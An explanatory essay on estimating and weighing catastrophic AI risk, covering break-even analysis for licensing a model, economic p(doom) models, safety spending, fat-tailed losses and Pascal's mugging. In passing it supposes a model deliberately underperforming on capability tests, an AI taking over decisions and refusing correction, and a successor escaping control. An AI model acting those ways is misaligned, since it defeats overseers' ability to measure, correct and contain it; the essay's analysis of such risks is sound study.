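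(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

The overall risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the calculation is flawed. Even if the calculated risk were zero, 10 in a million would remain. Beyond a certain point, the government would learn more from asking an independent group to look for mistakes than from refining the calculation.

Someone still has to judge how likely a flaw is and how large the risk would be if there were one. When the calculated risk is very small, allowing for a flaw can raise the estimate much more than it can lower it, but when the calculated risk is high, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

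The estimates for every AI scenario depend on test scores, so they will all be too low if testers fail to bring out what a model can do or if the model deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it in their calculations.

### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to find some of the harms analysts have missed. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that only God knows about. They want people to imagine as many of the last group as possible before those catastrophes happen.

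They model this on exercises that the United States already requires of insurers. In one, insurers had to estimate the likely losses from property damage, closed businesses and injured workers if a car bomb containing radioactive material exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified the time, the wind direction and the affected districts.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write similarly detailed accounts of AI catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance specialists estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The people who invent a disaster would therefore not also judge its probability. An agency would publish the results and commission the next account. The process could also reduce exaggerated fears, since some scenarios look much less plausible once somebody has to explain every step.

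Detailed accounts help insurers estimate losses but make probabilities harder to estimate. A bombing at one street corner on one Tuesday morning is far less likely than a similar attack somewhere in the country at some time that year. To get a useful total probability, the analysts would have to group similar scenarios without counting any twice. They would also never know how many scenarios they had failed to imagine, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove this uncertainty.

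Jackson and colleagues list many other unsolved problems, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the writers helped develop the SaferAI methodology, so some of these criticisms come from people who want the approach to succeed.

Most current risk models assume that the steps are independent, which is seldom justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating how each pair of quantities is related quickly becomes impractical, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45.

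Most risk models also describe a fixed situation, whereas attackers and defenders respond to each other. Because the models cover only some of the possible scenarios, many of their totals are best read as lower limits, which can show that a risk is large enough to act on but not that a system is safe.

Checking the results is the hardest problem, because analysts, like forecasters, have no past AI catastrophes to compare them with. Using AI systems as experts adds another difficulty, since they would be estimating dangers they might pose themselves.

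Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model separately, for example by comparing its estimate for one step with the result of a controlled trial. The laboratory trial showed that this can work by revealing that the forecasts for novices were too high. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do.

Such models may produce different estimates of the total risk but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. In the worked example, a safeguard that halved the chance of obtaining the materials would halve the risk from that route, even if every other number in the table were wrong. The government would still need to know whether the group could switch to another route.

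## Cost–benefit analysis of a small chance of catastrophe

A safeguard can halve a risk and still be a bad bargain if it costs too much. Cost–benefit analysis puts the risk and the cost on the same scale. For a single kind of catastrophe, a precaution is worth taking if:

reduction in probability × loss > benefit forgone

Dividing both sides by the loss gives the *break-even probability*, the reduction at which the precaution is worth exactly what it costs:

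break-even probability = benefit forgone / loss

### Solving the licensing example

In the licensing example, waiting a year forfeits 20,000 lives and the catastrophe would kill 10 million people:

20,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The government should delay licensing the model for the year of testing if the testing would lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 500, and license it now if the reduction would be smaller. It can decide without an exact probability, as long as it can judge whether the reduction is more or less than 1 in 500.

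The break-even probability is lower if clinics have alternatives. If existing models already deliver 90 per cent of the health gain, for example, waiting would lose only 2,000 lives, and the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 5,000.

It is easy to compare the break-even probability with the wrong number. What counts is how far the precaution lowers the risk, not how large the risk is. If testing would change nothing, a year's wait costs 20,000 lives and prevents no deaths, however dangerous the model is. (The government might then do better to refuse the licence altogether, which is a different precaution with a different cost.)

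The table assumes that a year of testing removes a tenth of the risk:

| Total risk | Reduction from testing | Expected lives saved by testing | If waiting forfeits 20,000 lives | If waiting forfeits 2,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 200 | 50,000 | Wait | Wait |
| 2% | 1 in 500 | 20,000 | Break-even | Wait |
| 0.5% | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | License now | Wait |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | License now | License now |

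If testing removed half the risk instead of a tenth, waiting would break even at a total risk of 0.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent. Two officials who agree on the total risk can therefore disagree about the licence if one expects testing to remove more of it.

The invented pathogen scenario gave a marginal risk of 4 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 500 over five years of use. At that level, testing would have to remove all of the risk to justify the wait. If other routes to mass death made the total risk six times as large, testing would have to remove only a sixth of it.

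### Posner's case for counting

Richard Posner, an American judge and law professor, argued for applying cost–benefit analysis to the worst disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He focused on asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. According to *The Big One*, a review by Parson (2007), Posner held that all four deserved more effort than they were getting, and that the analysis could help even where the estimates were only wide bounds or slightly informed speculation. He set aside attacks by superintelligent machines because he thought they would require decades more science.

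The method works well for asteroids because scientists can calculate how often they strike. Parson puts the expected toll at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all of it from the largest and rarest impacts. A government can compare that figure with the cost of a telescope, even though in almost every year asteroids kill no one.

Cost–benefit analysis works much less well for particle accelerators, because estimates of the risk vary so widely. Before a new machine started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people worried that its collisions might create a particle that would convert the whole Earth into a small, dense sphere. One team of physicists calculated that the chance was at most 1 in 500 million a year. Another team put the limit at 1 in 500,000 a year, but other assumptions gave limits from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion. With 6 billion people alive at the time,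 the highest limit means at most 120,000 expected deaths a year, and the lowest means at most about 0.01.

A wide range of estimates can still settle a decision if the whole range falls on the same side of the break-even point. If experts thought that a year of testing would cut the risk by between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50, the government should wait, even though the highest estimate is six times the lowest. If the range ran from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, the calculation would not settle the decision, but it would help the government identify which question to investigate.

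According to the formula, a government that licenses the model now to minimise expected deaths must think that testing would cut the risk by less than 1 in 500.

Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risks, found a gap in Posner's argument. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), he asked how anyone can know that society does too little about some risks and too much about others if nobody knows how big they are. Parson was also unconvinced by Posner's general method. Posner persuaded him to take each danger more seriously, but he thought the case for doing so relied on arguments particular to that danger.

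A government can use break-even analysis to work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify acting, but not whether it is that likely. This is a sound objection to the method when the lower bound on the probability is below the break-even point and the upper bound is above it. Some critics go further and dispute whether regulators should put numbers on such risks at all.

A small annual risk adds up over time. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) cites an official estimate that New Orleans had a 0.33 per cent chance each year of a flood like the one in 2005, which comes to almost 10 per cent over 30 years. In a licensing decision, this favours testing, because waiting forfeits one year of benefits, while a weakness that testers find and repair would have been a danger for as long as people used the model.

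### How much risk is higher income worth?

The licensing example weighs lives against lives, so it doesn't require putting a price on them. But much of the hoped-for benefit of AI is higher income, and weighing income against a risk of death means asking how much good the extra money would do. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses two simple models to study this question for AI that might kill everyone.

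Both models use a utility function, a formula for how well off someone is at a given level of consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Death has a utility of zero. Risk aversion, γ, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility can never exceed the constant ū.

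In Jones's simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as:

chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth in consumption

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly 6 years of consumption at the average of about $40,000 a year. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1% × 6, or 6 per cent. This is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should start using the AI.

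As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so they should stop taking the risk when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. When γ is 1, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 years of consumption when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. By then, the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three.

When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. This value reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction. This change to the utility function lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 33 per cent to 4 per cent.

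The result is just as sensitive to the yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 per cent of a year's consumption, which is more than the gain, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both probabilities "completely made up". His model explains why people who accept the same facts might disagree, but a government cannot rely on it to decide whether to proceed.

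It also implies that rich and poor people should disagree. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, someone on half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, so the expected loss is 5 per cent of a year's consumption and the gamble looks worthwhile. The case would be stronger still for people in the poorest countries if they received the extra income, but much of the evidence on languages, internet access and clinics gives reason to doubt that they would.

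### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's other model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in return for faster growth, with and without a halving of the death rate:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
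|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10 per cent growth does, because utility is already close to its ceiling. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) gives the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which nobody needs. (The slides put the acceptable risk at "2% or less" for both values of γ, but the paper has 4.9 per cent when γ is 2.)

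Longer lives make far more difference than higher consumption. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do, and Jones points out that they are measured in the same units as the risk. A person who wants to survive does not care whether cancer or AI would kill them, so an AI that removes a large risk of dying from cancer can justify a large risk of dying from AI.

Jones's argument is the strongest economic case for accepting some danger from AI, but it depends on an enormous health benefit. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in his model from 100 years to 200. The Kenyan trial did not show that a clinical assistant prevented any deaths. Jones also assumes that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would reject this assumption and accept less risk.

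Jones's limits also do not apply directly to a licence, because they come from comparing AI with a future that never has it, whereas a licensing decision is between having the model now and having it in a year. Someone who would accept a 4.9 per cent risk rather than give up AI for ever might still wait a year to reduce that risk to 4 per cent. Jones notes that delay may be the best choice while the risk is still falling. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, also called *The AI Dilemma*, examines such pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, a programming error had affected the original results, and pausing is the best choice in some cases.

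### Growiec and Prettner's model

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) present a more detailed model, in which AI does every economically valuable task better than people do. They ask what a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare, would choose.

Their route to disaster has four steps, each conditional on the ones before. Such AI arrives (p₁), it takes over the main decisions in society (p₂), and its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃). If its goals are good at first, it may still refuse correction when they later turn out to be harmful (p₄). The probability of doom is:

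p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each step has a probability of one half, the total probability is about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner choose values that reproduce well-known estimates of p(doom), but they stress that the values are only illustrations. They ask how high p(doom) could be before the planner would prefer to do without the technology.

In the model, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year without an AI takeover and by up to 40 per cent a year with one. The main takeover case uses 30 per cent, based on the past growth of computing power. The model assumes that growth this fast requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. That assumption is questionable, and it rules out the most attractive option, rapid growth with people still in charge.

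The planner adds up utility over all future time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C) × M dt

Here ρ is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later years, and M is the probability that humanity has survived until time t. Consumption C is a multiple of the minimum a person needs to stay alive, and utility is:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ), or log C when θ = 1

The number θ does the same job as Jones's γ. If the AI causes extinction either immediately or never, the planner accepts it as long as the probability of extinction is below:

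1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with safe AI)

With θ at 1 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, welfare is about 378 without the AI and 692 with safe AI, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 45 per cent. The highest acceptable risk falls to 0.28 per cent with θ at 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, and to about 0.001 per cent with θ at 2. If the risk instead rises continuously with consumption, the planner in their main case never accepts the technology.

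These low limits depend heavily on how far above bare survival people live today. The published results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, as if somebody who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. With θ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's models. If people today consumed 100 times the minimum instead, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28 per cent to about 6 per cent, so the claim that almost no risk is tolerable is much less secure than it looks.

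Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make the AI safe. They use θ = 1, which favours taking risks. In one case, humanity faces a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the takeover and, if it survives, another 1 per cent chance 50 years later. They find that the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove both risks. With 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, the figure is 25 per cent.

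The arithmetic is easiest to follow for the immediate risk alone. A 1 per cent chance of losing welfare of 692 is an expected loss of 6.92. Giving up a share s of consumption for ever lowers welfare by −log(1 − s)/ρ. Setting the two equal gives:

s = 1 − e^(−0.03 × 6.92) ≈ 19%

This result is less sensitive to assumptions than the limits on acceptable risk are. If today's consumption were only 100 times the minimum, the share would fall from 19 to 14 per cent.

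In an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, giving up a quarter of consumption means reaching each level of income only about a year late. On these assumptions, the planner would also accept a delay of about a year if it removed both risks completely. The model does not address whether any delay could do that.

### How much to spend on safety

Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on making AI safe, citing estimates that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. But the willingness to pay for complete safety is only an upper limit on what safety work could be worth. Whether more spending is justified also depends on how much it would reduce the risk.

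In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with the value that American agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

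He then allows for spending that only partly works. If people spend x, the remaining risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In the main case, the risk over the next ten years without any spending (δ₀) is 1 per cent, and the share of it that spending could ever remove (φ) is one half. The parameter α sets how quickly spending removes that share, and spending a full year's output would remove half of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

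A rough version of the calculation shows when spending is worthwhile at all. After ten years, an average person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption in today's terms. Multiplying this by the half a percentage point of risk that money can remove gives 0.6 of a year's output. Spending pays only if:

share of removable risk that a year's output removes × number of years × 0.6 > 1

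In the main case, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money were one-fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the optimal amount to spend would be zero.

To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent and similarly wide ranges for the other inputs. The best spending level averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they do not imply a two-in-three chance that spending at least 1 per cent is right.

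The weakest input is the effect of spending on risk. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of research removes, and there is little reason to expect a small programme's results to continue at a vastly larger scale. For the United States, 15.8 per cent of output is about $4.5 trillion a year. If spending rose suddenly to that level, trained researchers would run out long before the money did, and some of the work might make AI more capable without making it safer. There is no strong case for any particular share of output, but there is a strong case for spending much more than $50 million, since it would hold even if Jones's figure were a thousand times too high.

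A government also faces threats other than AI. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that cost–benefit analysis can fail when it considers global disasters one at a time, because protection against one changes how much people would pay for protection against another. If separate studies of AI, pandemics and nuclear war each recommended spending 40 per cent of output, each might be correct if the other two threats did not exist, but following all three would take 120 per cent of output.

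### Discounting and future generations

So far, the licensing example has counted a death next year and a death in 50 years as equally bad. Economists usually give later benefits and losses less weight. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, 10 million deaths ten years from now count as about 7.4 million today, and the break-even probability rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 370. For a catastrophe 50 years away, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 114, which makes the precaution harder to justify.

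It makes sense to discount future money because people can invest what they have now, and because they will probably be richer later, so an extra euro will do them less good. Neither is a reason to count a death for less because it happens later. A constant chance of extinction from other causes is a better reason to discount future deaths, because a future that may never arrive should count for less. In Growiec and Prettner's model, including this chance has the same effect as adding it to the discount rate. Where the harm is mostly deaths, a government should at least check whether its decision changes when the discount rate is close to zero.

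A lower discount rate can make a planner either more or less cautious about AI. If AI were certain to cause extinction at a known later date, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's main case would accept it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 per cent raises that minimum to about 3,570 years. For an immediate gamble, they say that a more patient planner accepts more risk because the rewards of growth lie in the future. Their results support this when θ is 1, where the highest acceptable risk rises from 45 to 88 per cent, but not when θ is 1.5, where it falls from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent.

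Jones similarly finds that the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI lowers the death rate. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not affect the death rate, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate.

The second result depends on how the model counts people. Jones measures welfare by adding up everyone's utility, and the population becomes larger when fewer people die and births continue at the same rate. In his simplest example, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so by this measure it would be worth a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who cares about how well people live, not how many there are, has no reason to accept that gamble.

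Counting future generations can also make precautions more valuable. Jones's estimate of 15.8 per cent of output excludes them, and it rises to 29.5 per cent if he counts as many future people as are alive today. His main conclusion changes little, because his case for substantial spending already holds for people who care only about themselves.

The break-even risk reduction also shrinks as more future people are counted. If the catastrophe in the licensing example killed all 8 billion people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 1 in 400,000. Counting another 8 billion future people would lower that threshold to 1 in 800,000. Counting a trillion would lower it to about 1 in 50 million, a change far too small for any test or expert to detect. The assumed number of future people then determines the answer, and that number has no obvious upper limit.

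## When the worst case dominates the calculation

Both the assumed number of future people and the assumed likelihood of the largest disasters can dominate an expected-loss calculation. Even in a calculation that counts only people alive today, the largest disasters can account for most of the expected loss if they are not much rarer than smaller ones.

### How a fat tail adds up

Imagine a kind of disaster that comes in five sizes, from 1,000 deaths to 10 million. If each tenfold rise in deaths makes a disaster ten times less likely, every size adds the same number of expected deaths. If the likelihood falls only fivefold at each step, the largest size adds the most:

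| Deaths | Yearly chance, falling tenfold | Expected deaths a year | Yearly chance, falling fivefold | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 2% | 200 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.4% | 400 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 100 | 0.08% | 800 |
| 10 million | 0.001% | 100 | 0.016% | 1,600 |

In the fivefold case, the total is 3,100 expected deaths a year, and more than half of them come from a disaster that happens about once in 6,000 years. If the likelihood fell twentyfold at each step, each contribution would be half the previous one, and the total would stay below 200 no matter how many larger disasters the table included.

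With the fivefold fall, there is a 78 per cent chance that 50 years will pass without any of the three largest disasters. An estimate based on such a period would average about 300 deaths a year, a tenth of the true figure.

The licensing example leaves out this effect because it considers only one size of catastrophe. Suppose a year of testing would lower the chance of 10 million deaths by 1 in 2,000. That would save 5,000 lives in expectation, too few to justify losing 20,000 by waiting. But testing might also lower the chance of 100 million deaths by 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a billion deaths by 1 in 50,000. These reductions would save another 10,000 and 20,000 lives in expectation, bringing the total to 35,000, so the government should wait. The billion-death catastrophe accounts for most of that total, and no test could measure a change of 1 in 50,000 in its probability.

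Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, describes a way to check for this problem, using the example of building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners work out a safe distance for houses by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. They then lower the cutoff to 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the distance settles near 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes hardly matter. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best distance until somebody decides which earthquakes to leave out.

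### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change may be a problem of this second kind. His "dismal theorem", which he set out in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), starts from the standard utility function that Jones also uses for AI. If C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a little extra consumption is:

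C^(−γ)

With risk aversion γ at 2, an extra euro is worth 100 times as much to someone living on a tenth of today's consumption. Weitzman asks how much consumption people today would give up to guarantee one more unit in the future. Apart from discounting, the answer is the average of C^(−γ) over the futures they think possible, weighted by probability, where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's.

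Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve. If people know how wide the curve is, very low values of C are so improbable that the average is finite. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true width may be larger than their estimate. To allow for that, they have to replace the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails.

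The two curves look almost the same in the middle but differ enormously in the tails. If people know the width, the chance of a result more than six widths below the average is about one in a billion. If they estimate it from five observations, the chance is about one in 1,100. Even with 50 observations, it is roughly 100 times what the bell curve implies. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

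The theorem holds because, as the possible fall in log consumption gets larger, its probability shrinks like a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the average value of an extra unit has no upper limit. Weitzman shows that the same thing happens with many other probability curves, as long as their width is uncertain.

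He does not think that anyone would really pay an infinite amount. To get a finite answer, he sets a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and links it to a number λ, which measures how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With λ at 100, it would give up about 1 per cent of its consumption to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance. When γ is 2, the share of consumption worth paying to remove a probability q of destruction is:

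qλ / (1 + qλ)

For a risk of 0.5 per cent, the share is 33 per cent if λ is 100, 83 per cent if it is 1,000 and 98 per cent if it is 10,000. Weitzman considers 100 a rough figure for one person's life and assumes that the figure for a whole civilisation would be much higher, but does not know how much higher. So the finite answer depends heavily on the value of λ for a civilisation, which nobody can measure.

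### Nordhaus's objections

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions. According to his 2010 draft, the value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail of the probability distribution must be fat enough for that to matter.

Nordhaus argues that near-zero consumption should be treated as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. The standard utility function makes it infinitely bad, which implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves like that, and it is hard to see why one should.

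Whether a tail is fat enough for the worst case to dominate depends on the degree of risk aversion, γ. Suppose each further halving of consumption is eight times less likely than the one before. If γ is 2, each halving makes an extra euro four times as valuable, so the contributions to the euro's average value shrink and their total is finite. If γ is 3, each halving makes the euro eight times as valuable, so the contributions stay equal and their total has no limit. Weitzman's tail is fatter than this because he applies the uncertainty to the logarithm of consumption.

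To measure tails in real data, Nordhaus studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated an exponent for how quickly larger falls become rarer, where 3 corresponds to the eightfold drop per halving. His estimates, including some from a second dataset on richer countries, ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

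This conclusion seems too reassuring. Nordhaus's rule uses the exponent for the probability of each level of consumption, but he estimated the exponent for the probability of falling below a level. The second exponent is higher by one. With an estimated exponent of 3, the theorem therefore applies once γ reaches 3, and with his lowest estimates it applies at about 2.3. The data also describe single countries in trouble while the rest of the world carried on, so they provide little evidence about a disaster that hits every country at once.

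Weitzman had already answered the complaint about infinity in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepts that any sensible limit on the loss removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the limit. He wants economists to keep using cost–benefit analysis and to show how much their results change with assumptions about extremes. He also denies that the theorem proves disaster is coming. He thinks people were right to worry about how to avoid nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even though they could not calculate its probability.

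Weitzman has the stronger argument about the limit, but Nordhaus's other point, that the theorem does not include policies, matters more for a licensing decision. If nothing can be done about the very worst outcomes, their size should not affect the choice between the available options. For example, a year of testing could reveal how a model helps people make weapons, but not how a far more capable successor might escape control. In that case, preventing such an escape should not count as a benefit of the testing.

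Nobody cited here has shown that losses from AI have a tail fat enough for the theorem to apply. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among possible nightmares, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement", but neither estimates how likely such losses are. There is still reason to suspect a fat tail, because Weitzman's reasoning about scarce data seems to fit AI. People have only a few years' experience with these systems, which are changing rapidly. If the government counts only deaths among people now alive, however, the loss cannot exceed about 8 billion deaths, so the theorem's infinity cannot arise.

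### Pascal's mugging

A single outcome with a large enough value can also make a calculation go wrong. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. If he hands it over, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would lose, so he gives up his wallet.

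Earlier in the story, Pascal sensibly refuses offers of money. He thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents, but a much smaller chance of his repaying 2,000 times as much. If every tenfold rise in a promise makes it more than ten times less credible, larger promises have lower expected value, just as larger disasters add less when the tail is thin. The mugger avoids this problem by claiming powers that could produce any amount of happiness. Once Pascal gives that claim some fixed probability, however small, a large enough promise will outweigh the low probability.

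Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, but it is hard to find a rule that avoids it without causing other problems. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends the view that for any sure benefit and any tiny probability, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Its main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life and spending it on research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future.

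One of his arguments proceeds by small steps. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999 per cent seems better than saving one life for certain. It also seems worth lowering that probability by another millionth of its value to save vastly more lives, and then making the same trade again. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving one life for certain.

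Wilkinson credits this argument to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who developed it with Teruji Thomas in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. It leaves a choice between three unattractive positions, which a health minister could face as follows:

- She accepts the conclusion. She should then hand over the whole health budget to anyone who promises enough happy lives, however unlikely the promise is.
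- She stops making the trade at some probability, say one in a million. She would then prefer a treatment with slightly more than that chance of saving one child to a treatment with slightly less than that chance of saving everyone on Earth.
- She denies that being better carries over from one step to the next. She could then prefer each plan to the one before it and still prefer the first plan to the last, so she might pay for a series of "improvements" that brought her back to where she started.

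### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton takes the second position. According to Wilkinson, Monton proposes ignoring outcomes that are improbable enough, partly because people live only once. Someone who could repeat a gamble indefinitely would eventually win the rare prize, but a person with one life will almost certainly lose the stake.

Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life but less convincing in ethics, where many people make many decisions and some of the gambles will pay off. That reply works for moderately small probabilities but is much weaker for one as small as Pascal's. If all 8 billion people alive took a gamble like his every day, they would wait about 3,400 years on average for one success. The reply also fails for gambles that risk extinction, since nobody would be left to benefit from later wins.

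A serious weakness of ignoring small probabilities is that people can divide a risk into pieces small enough to ignore. In the invented pathogen scenario, the chance of catastrophe with the model was one in 2,000 per year, or about one in 18 million per hour. A government that ignored anything below one in a million could license the model for an hour at a time and never count the risk. To prevent this, it would have to apply its limit to the whole period of use, but then it would need a rule for which decisions to group together.

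Another reply to the mugger is that extra lives add less and less value, up to a ceiling. Wilkinson objects that the right choice would then depend on irrelevant facts. If many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, the total value would already be closer to the ceiling, so a gamble to save lives today could become less attractive.

Wilkinson also gives reasons to distrust people's instincts about small chances. In one experiment, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk. Instincts that treat 1 per cent as zero are a poor guide to chances of one in a quadrillion. These instincts could still be right, however. Wilkinson shows that refusing the gamble has drawbacks, but his arguments don't make it much easier to accept.

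*Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that a blanket refusal of such gambles conflicts with three very plausible principles, but that a positive case for accepting them needs more contentious ones. This suggests an intermediate position: a person could leave some of these choices unranked, treating neither the sure benefit nor the gamble as better. That seems the most honest response to the philosophical problem, but a minister still has to decide what to fund.

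### Whether AI is a mugging

Many experts disagree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny, which is what critics may mean when they dismiss worries about it as a Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38 per cent, is about 38 trillion times the probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise. These estimates are unreliable, but that doesn't justify treating the chance as tiny.

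The effect of a single action is much smaller than the total risk, but it can still save many lives in expectation. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 5 per cent and the combined work of 50,000 people would lower it to 4 per cent. Each person's share of the reduction is one in 5 million. With 8 billion lives at stake, that share is worth 1,600 expected lives.

People often have good reason to act on small probabilities in ordinary life. Suppose a seat belt saves the driver's life on one car journey in 10 million. In a country where people make 10 billion journeys a year, seat belts save 1,000 lives a year, and each driver is right to wear one. A voter may have a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, but if the better result is worth €1,000 to each of 50 million people, the vote has an expected value of €5,000 to the country. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* uses the comparison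 with voting to defend work on causes that might otherwise look like Pascal's muggings.

Wearing a seat belt and voting differ from accepting the mugger's offer because their small chances of making a difference are based on evidence, such as counts of crashes and close elections, and add up to a large effect when many people act. Nobody has any evidence about magic from another dimension, and nothing suggests that one miracle would happen if 10 quadrillion people handed over their wallets.

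The comparison does not justify every argument about AI. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future. A stranger in a pub asks a drinker for a pint, arguing that there is a tiny but real chance that an everyday action could change humanity's fate. The premises are all more realistic than those in Bostrom's story, but the request is no more persuasive, because the drinker has no idea whether buying the pint would make humanity's future better or worse.

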